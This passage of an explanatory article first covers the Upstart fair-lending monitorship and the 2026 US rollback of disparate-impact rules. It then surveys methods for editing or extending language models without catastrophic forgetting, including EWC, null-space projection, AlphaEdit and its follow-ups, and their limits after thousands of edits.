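Upstart also proposed reaching underserved borrowers through a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows for economically disadvantaged groups. The programme would have offered lower interest rates to some applicants, identified by neighbourhood, and each lender would have decided whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the plan or endorse it, but took no view on its merits. Because the programme would have changed loan prices rather than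 the model, it did not depend on finding a fairer model of equal accuracy.

### What US law required

The dispute was about a standard that courts had never settled. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a policy can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The plaintiff first shows that the policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The company can then show that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less harm.

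For lending, the doctrine has come from two laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Relman Colfax found no court decision on how accurate an alternative lending model has to be. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test was whether a less harmful method could "reasonably" achieve the business need as well. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court case on employment. In 2013 the US housing department chose not to use that phrase in its rule for the Fair Housing Act. Relman Colfax thought a court would probably accept Model 2, but acknowledged that one might instead require a model as accurate as the existing one.

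These laws also limit how a lender can reduce a disparity. With few exceptions, a lender may not use race or sex as an input to a credit model, or use a variable that predicts default only because it stands in for one of them. A lender can therefore search for a model with a smaller disparity, but it generally cannot set a separate approval threshold for each group. Some experiments in earlier sections did set separate thresholds.

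### The changes of 2026

In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, removed the rule on which the monitor's argument had partly relied. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers challenging the decision, describes three changes. Regulation B no longer bans lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It now prohibits some types of special purpose credit programme. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they marketed loans or opened branches.

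The change to special purpose credit programmes affects the kind of plan Upstart had proposed. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported that the bureau also withdrew its 2020 advice to lenders on setting up these programmes in June 2026. According to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, the bureau considered the advice out of date after it changed the lending rules.

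The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases under federal discrimination law in August 2026. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that this matched the policy of other federal agencies.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes to Regulation B. The Legal Defense Fund, which helped set up the Upstart monitorship, is one of their representatives. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the CFPB's decision.

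The changes weaken the federal pressure on lenders to search for fairer models, but some legal reasons to do so remain. Regulation B does not govern claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. States can also make their own rules. New Jersey introduced a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

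That objection could also apply to a search for less discriminatory models. In Laufer and colleagues' experiments, no model used a person's group to make a prediction, but the researchers used it to decide which model to keep. A lender that did the same would treat two applicants with identical inputs alike, but it would have chosen its model partly for the effect on a protected group.

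## Learning something new without losing what the network already does

Retraining a large language model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers usually change the existing network, for example to teach it a new task or correct a fact. Preserving the network's existing behaviour is then the primary objective, and learning the new task or fact is the secondary one. Ordinary training on new data doesn't protect the old behaviour, so performance on earlier tasks can fall sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

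### A penalty on changing important weights

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argued that because many settings of an overparameterised network's weights perform the old task equally well, one that also performs the new task probably lies close to its current weights. They offered this as a reason to expect success but did not prove it. The number of directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the old task does not show how close such a setting is.

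Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on the new task with the loss

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here w* is the set of weights learned on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring with stiffness proportional to Fᵢ. Fᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared gradient, with respect to weight i, of the log probability that the network assigns to an answer. Near a minimum it approximates the second derivative of the old loss, so a large value marks a weight that the old task depends on. Once training on the old task ends, EWC needs only w* and F, not the old data.

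Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in error. When two tasks shuffled most of the image differently, the network used largely separate weights for them in its early layers but shared the layers near the output.

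They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for at most one point, awarded for human-level play. The total stayed below one without EWC. Agents trained with EWC learned several games, but they scored less than ten separately trained networks would have. The agents also had a short-term memory for each game and a few weights specific to it, so their performance did not depend on EWC alone.

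To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise in the null space of the Fisher matrix should not have affected the score, but it did as much harm as noise added to all the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that EWC overstates how certain it is that certain weights don't matter.

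EWC can also restrict the weights too much, because the diagonal of the matrix treats each weight separately. In the three-weight model from the first section, suppose the old task is to fit the two training examples and the new task is to close the gap between the two new people. The old weights are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the diagonal of the Hessian is (1, 1, 2). EWC therefore penalises changes to all three weights, even though moving them together along (−1, −1, 1) keeps the old loss at zero. With λ = 1 and (w₁ − w₃)² as the new loss, EWC ends at (1/2, 1/3, 7/12), where the gap is still 1/12 and both training outputs are now wrong by 1/12. Using the full Hessian instead gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which closes the gap and still fits both training examples exactly.

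In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting. They also found that EWC made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

### A limit on the old loss

If some of the old data are still available, a developer can constrain the old loss directly. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Data*, did this for models that generate molecules, human movements and time series from written descriptions. Such data are plentiful, but few examples have descriptions. Their method first trains a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on all the examples without any text. It then fine-tunes the model on the described examples:

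minimise L_text(w) subject to L_data(w) ≤ ξ

L_text measures how well the model removes noise when it has the description, and L_data measures how well it does so without the description. The limit ξ is the lowest value that L_data reached in the first stage. Wang and colleagues solve this lexicographic problem with the dynamic barrier method. (Their printed algorithm swaps the two losses, but their definitions make clear which is which.) They report that their generated data matched the descriptions better than data from existing methods.

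They acknowledge that the limit may be too strict, and they allow a looser one, which turns the problem into optimisation within a tolerance. The protection also has a gap, because the first stage computes L_data on all the examples but fine-tuning computes it only on those with descriptions. If no one has described a certain type of molecule, the model could forget how to generate it without breaking the constraint.

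### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Null-space projection protects the outputs of a single layer instead of the loss. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the columns of K are the inputs whose outputs must stay the same. If a change D satisfies DK = 0, then

(W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

The layer's outputs on those inputs do not change, however large D is. If nothing else in the network changes, its final outputs on them stay the same too.

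Take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights W = (3, 5), and protect the input (1, 0), whose output is 3. The condition DK = 0 means that the first entry of D must be zero. The matrix P that keeps only the second coordinate therefore turns any change into a permitted one:

P = [0 0; 0 1], so (a, b)P = (0, b)

Suppose the output for the input (1, 1) should rise from 8 to 10. The smallest weight change that achieves this is (1, 1), but it also raises the protected output from 3 to 4. The permitted change (0, 2) gives W = (3, 7), which produces 10 for the new input and keeps the protected output at 3.

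The example also shows three limits of the method:

- **Some edits are impossible.** No permitted change affects the output for (2, 0), because this input is a multiple of the protected one.
- **Some edits need large changes.** Raising the output for (1, 0.1) by 2 requires the change (0, 20).
- **Other inputs have no protection.** The change (0, 2) moves the output for (0, 1) from 5 to 7, and the change (0, 20) moves it to 25.

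### Editing facts in a language model

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to facts in language models. It builds on earlier work that treats one of the matrices in a model's feed-forward layers as a store of facts. The input to the matrix, called a key, represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in". The output, called a value, represents the answer. Editing a fact means changing the matrix so that the fact's key produces a new value.

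An earlier method, MEMIT, minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty for disturbing old ones. AlphaEdit replaces that penalty with a projection P and minimises

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K_p holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits, though only through a penalty.

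Nobody can list all the facts stored in a language model, so Fang and colleagues estimate P from the keys K₀ of 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and take P as the projection onto the span of the rest.

Each of three models received 2,000 edits, 100 at a time. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. The table gives the percentage of prompts, in their original wording and reworded, on which the model preferred the new answer. The last column gives the percentage of questions about similar subjects on which it still preferred the correct answer.

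| Model | Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 8 billion parameters | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
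| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit was better than MEMIT on every measure. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 also kept its scores on six general language tests, whereas the other methods had ruined the model after 2,000. But accuracy on subjects similar to the edited ones fell by 8 to 22 points, even though in theory preserved knowledge stays unchanged.

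### The cut-off behind the guarantee

The guarantee requires directions orthogonal to all 100,000 keys. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that there are usually none, because every eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is positive and so only D = 0 satisfies DK₀ = 0 exactly. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

Moving one output's weights a distance s along a direction with eigenvalue μ causes a total squared error of μs² in that output on the protected keys. With μ = 0.01, an edit of length 0.1 causes a squared error of 0.0001. If 1,000 such edits all point the same way, the total distance is 100 and the squared error is 100, a million times that of one edit. Liu and colleagues measured this leakage on LLaMA3 and found that it grew steadily over 2,000 edits, often exceeding MEMIT's.

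Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the projection does very little with this cut-off. In the LLaMA3 layer they examined, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above it. The model's feed-forward layers have 14,336 inputs, so P is almost the identity matrix and leaves the edit nearly unchanged. Switching the projection off barely affected the results over most of the range of penalty strengths they tried. The penalty on the size of the change mattered more, and the edits failed when it was very weak.

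They then lowered the cut-off to protect more directions. Accuracy on similar subjects improved, but far fewer edits succeeded, because the protected directions also carried information needed for the new facts. Fang and colleagues had reported large gains from adding the projection to other editing methods, but Yang and colleagues' test is more informative about AlphaEdit itself, because they removed only the projection and kept everything else the same.

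Like EWC, their own method, FisherEdit, penalises each weight's change in proportion to its Fisher information, instead of using a projection. They estimate the Fisher information from 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3, accuracy on similar subjects was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for a penalty that treats all weights alike. Weighting the penalty by importance therefore helped by only 3.5 points, and 1,000 edits is too few to show whether FisherEdit avoids the failures that AlphaEdit shows after more edits.

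### What happens after thousands of edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original success rates at 2,000 edits and then continued editing up to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the model preferred the new answer. Since the test compares only two answers, a model that has lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%.

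| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Llama3-8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on yes/no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

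Suresh and Hariharan could not explain why GPT-J recovered, and they suggest that the evaluation may be at fault. Liu and colleagues' results make that more likely. Liu's team made the edits one at a time, which is harder, and required the new answer to be the most probable of all possible answers. AlphaEdit's success rate on GPT-J was still 95.9% after 5,000 edits and 82.6% after 10,000, but on LLaMA3 and Qwen3 it was zero by 5,000.

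MEMIT, extended to protect earlier edits, still scored 87.1% on LLaMA3 after 5,000 edits, so a penalty worked for more edits than the projection did. By 10,000 edits, its score had also fallen to zero. BetaEdit combines the two approaches by restoring MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts and recomputing the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the new ones. It scored 73.2% on LLaMA3 after 10,000 edits, and general knowledge declined only slightly. However, accuracy on similar subjects was 10.2%, about half the unedited model's 21.8% on this stricter test.

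AlphaEdit also forgets its own edits. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, checked the first 100 facts they had edited in Llama-3-8B again after 2,000 edits. Accuracy on them had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit but by only 2% with EvoEdit, which removes the directions used by each edit from the projection:

P_new = P_old − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are the directions in which the latest keys extend beyond what P already protects. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit had a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. However, EvoEdit's accuracy on similar subjects was 63.9%, well below that of an unedited model.

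AlphaEdit works poorly on some models. Suresh and Hariharan found success rates below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 after 2,000 edits. They suspect that it fails on Gemma-2 because the model rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so a change to the matrix doesn't have the effect the formula assumes. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, which a fault in the published code only partly explained.

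### Why the freedom runs out

Under EvoEdit's formula, if a layer has m inputs and r independent keys are protected, permitted changes can use only m − r directions. Each new fact that must survive later edits removes up to one more direction. In the two-input example, protecting both (1, 0) and (1, 1) leaves no permitted change except zero. In Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits with independent keys could use up 10,000 of a layer's 14,336 directions, not counting those needed to protect what the model already knew.

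New edits cause problems even before every direction is protected. An edit can use only Pk, the part of the new key k that lies outside the protected directions. If the new value differs from the old one by R, the smallest permitted weight change has a squared size of ‖R‖²/‖Pk‖². For a randomly oriented key, with r of m directions protected, this squared size is about m/(m − r) times what it would be without protection. It doubles when half the directions are protected and is ten times as large when 90% are. Larger changes do more damage to the network's outputs on unprotected inputs.

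Real keys are not random, and when they overlap, editing fails after far fewer edits. Editing methods normally use the key for the last word of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys were very similar. Even with earlier edits protected, the success rate on LLaMA3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. With subject keys, it was 95.6% after 2,000.

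Whether a network runs out of unused directions depends partly on the threshold a developer sets for counting a direction as unused. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that about 314 usable directions remained in the fullest layer after a model had learned ten tasks. The paper describes the null space as weakly used rather than empty. The number of remaining directions is reassuring for ten tasks, but AlphaEdit's leakage also comes from weakly used directions.

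*MuEdit* (2026) deals with tasks whose null spaces hardly overlap. When two tasks conflict too much, it stops protecting some directions so that the edit can use them, which loses some of the old behaviour.

### Inputs outside the sample

The other weakness is that P depends on a sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which merges edits made by several parties, notes that this alone would make the projection approximate. Even without a cut-off, knowledge that the Wikipedia sample does not represent is not guaranteed to be protected.

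*LOKI* (2026) avoids sampling by using the null space of the weights, the directions u for which Wu = 0. The paper proves, under an assumption about the training data, that this null space contains every direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. Guaranteeing that a change preserves the outputs for those inputs would require the converse, that every direction in the null space is orthogonal to them. For example, the null space of the weights (3, 0) contains (0, 1), but changing the weights along that direction to (3, 2) moves the output for the input (1, 1) from 3 to 5. The method may still work well in practice, and it limits the size of each change as a further precaution.

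Sampling matters particularly for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Two methods apply null-space projection to safety, with different primary objectives. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) protects general ability by projecting the updates from safety training so that they don't change how the model processes a sample of general inputs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) protects safety while fine-tuning a model for a new task. It keeps the layers' responses to a sample of harmful prompts fixed and starts the training in directions that matter little for safety.

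In both cases the projection covers only the inputs that the sampled prompts produce and combinations of those inputs. A harmful request in an unfamiliar style or language can produce inputs outside that range, and fine-tuning can then change the model's response. Suresh and Hariharan's results show that edits to ordinary facts, unrelated to safety, can cause this kind of damage. They tested the edited models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B began with the best score of the four models and kept it for about 5,000 edits, but its score then fell sharply to the level of the others.
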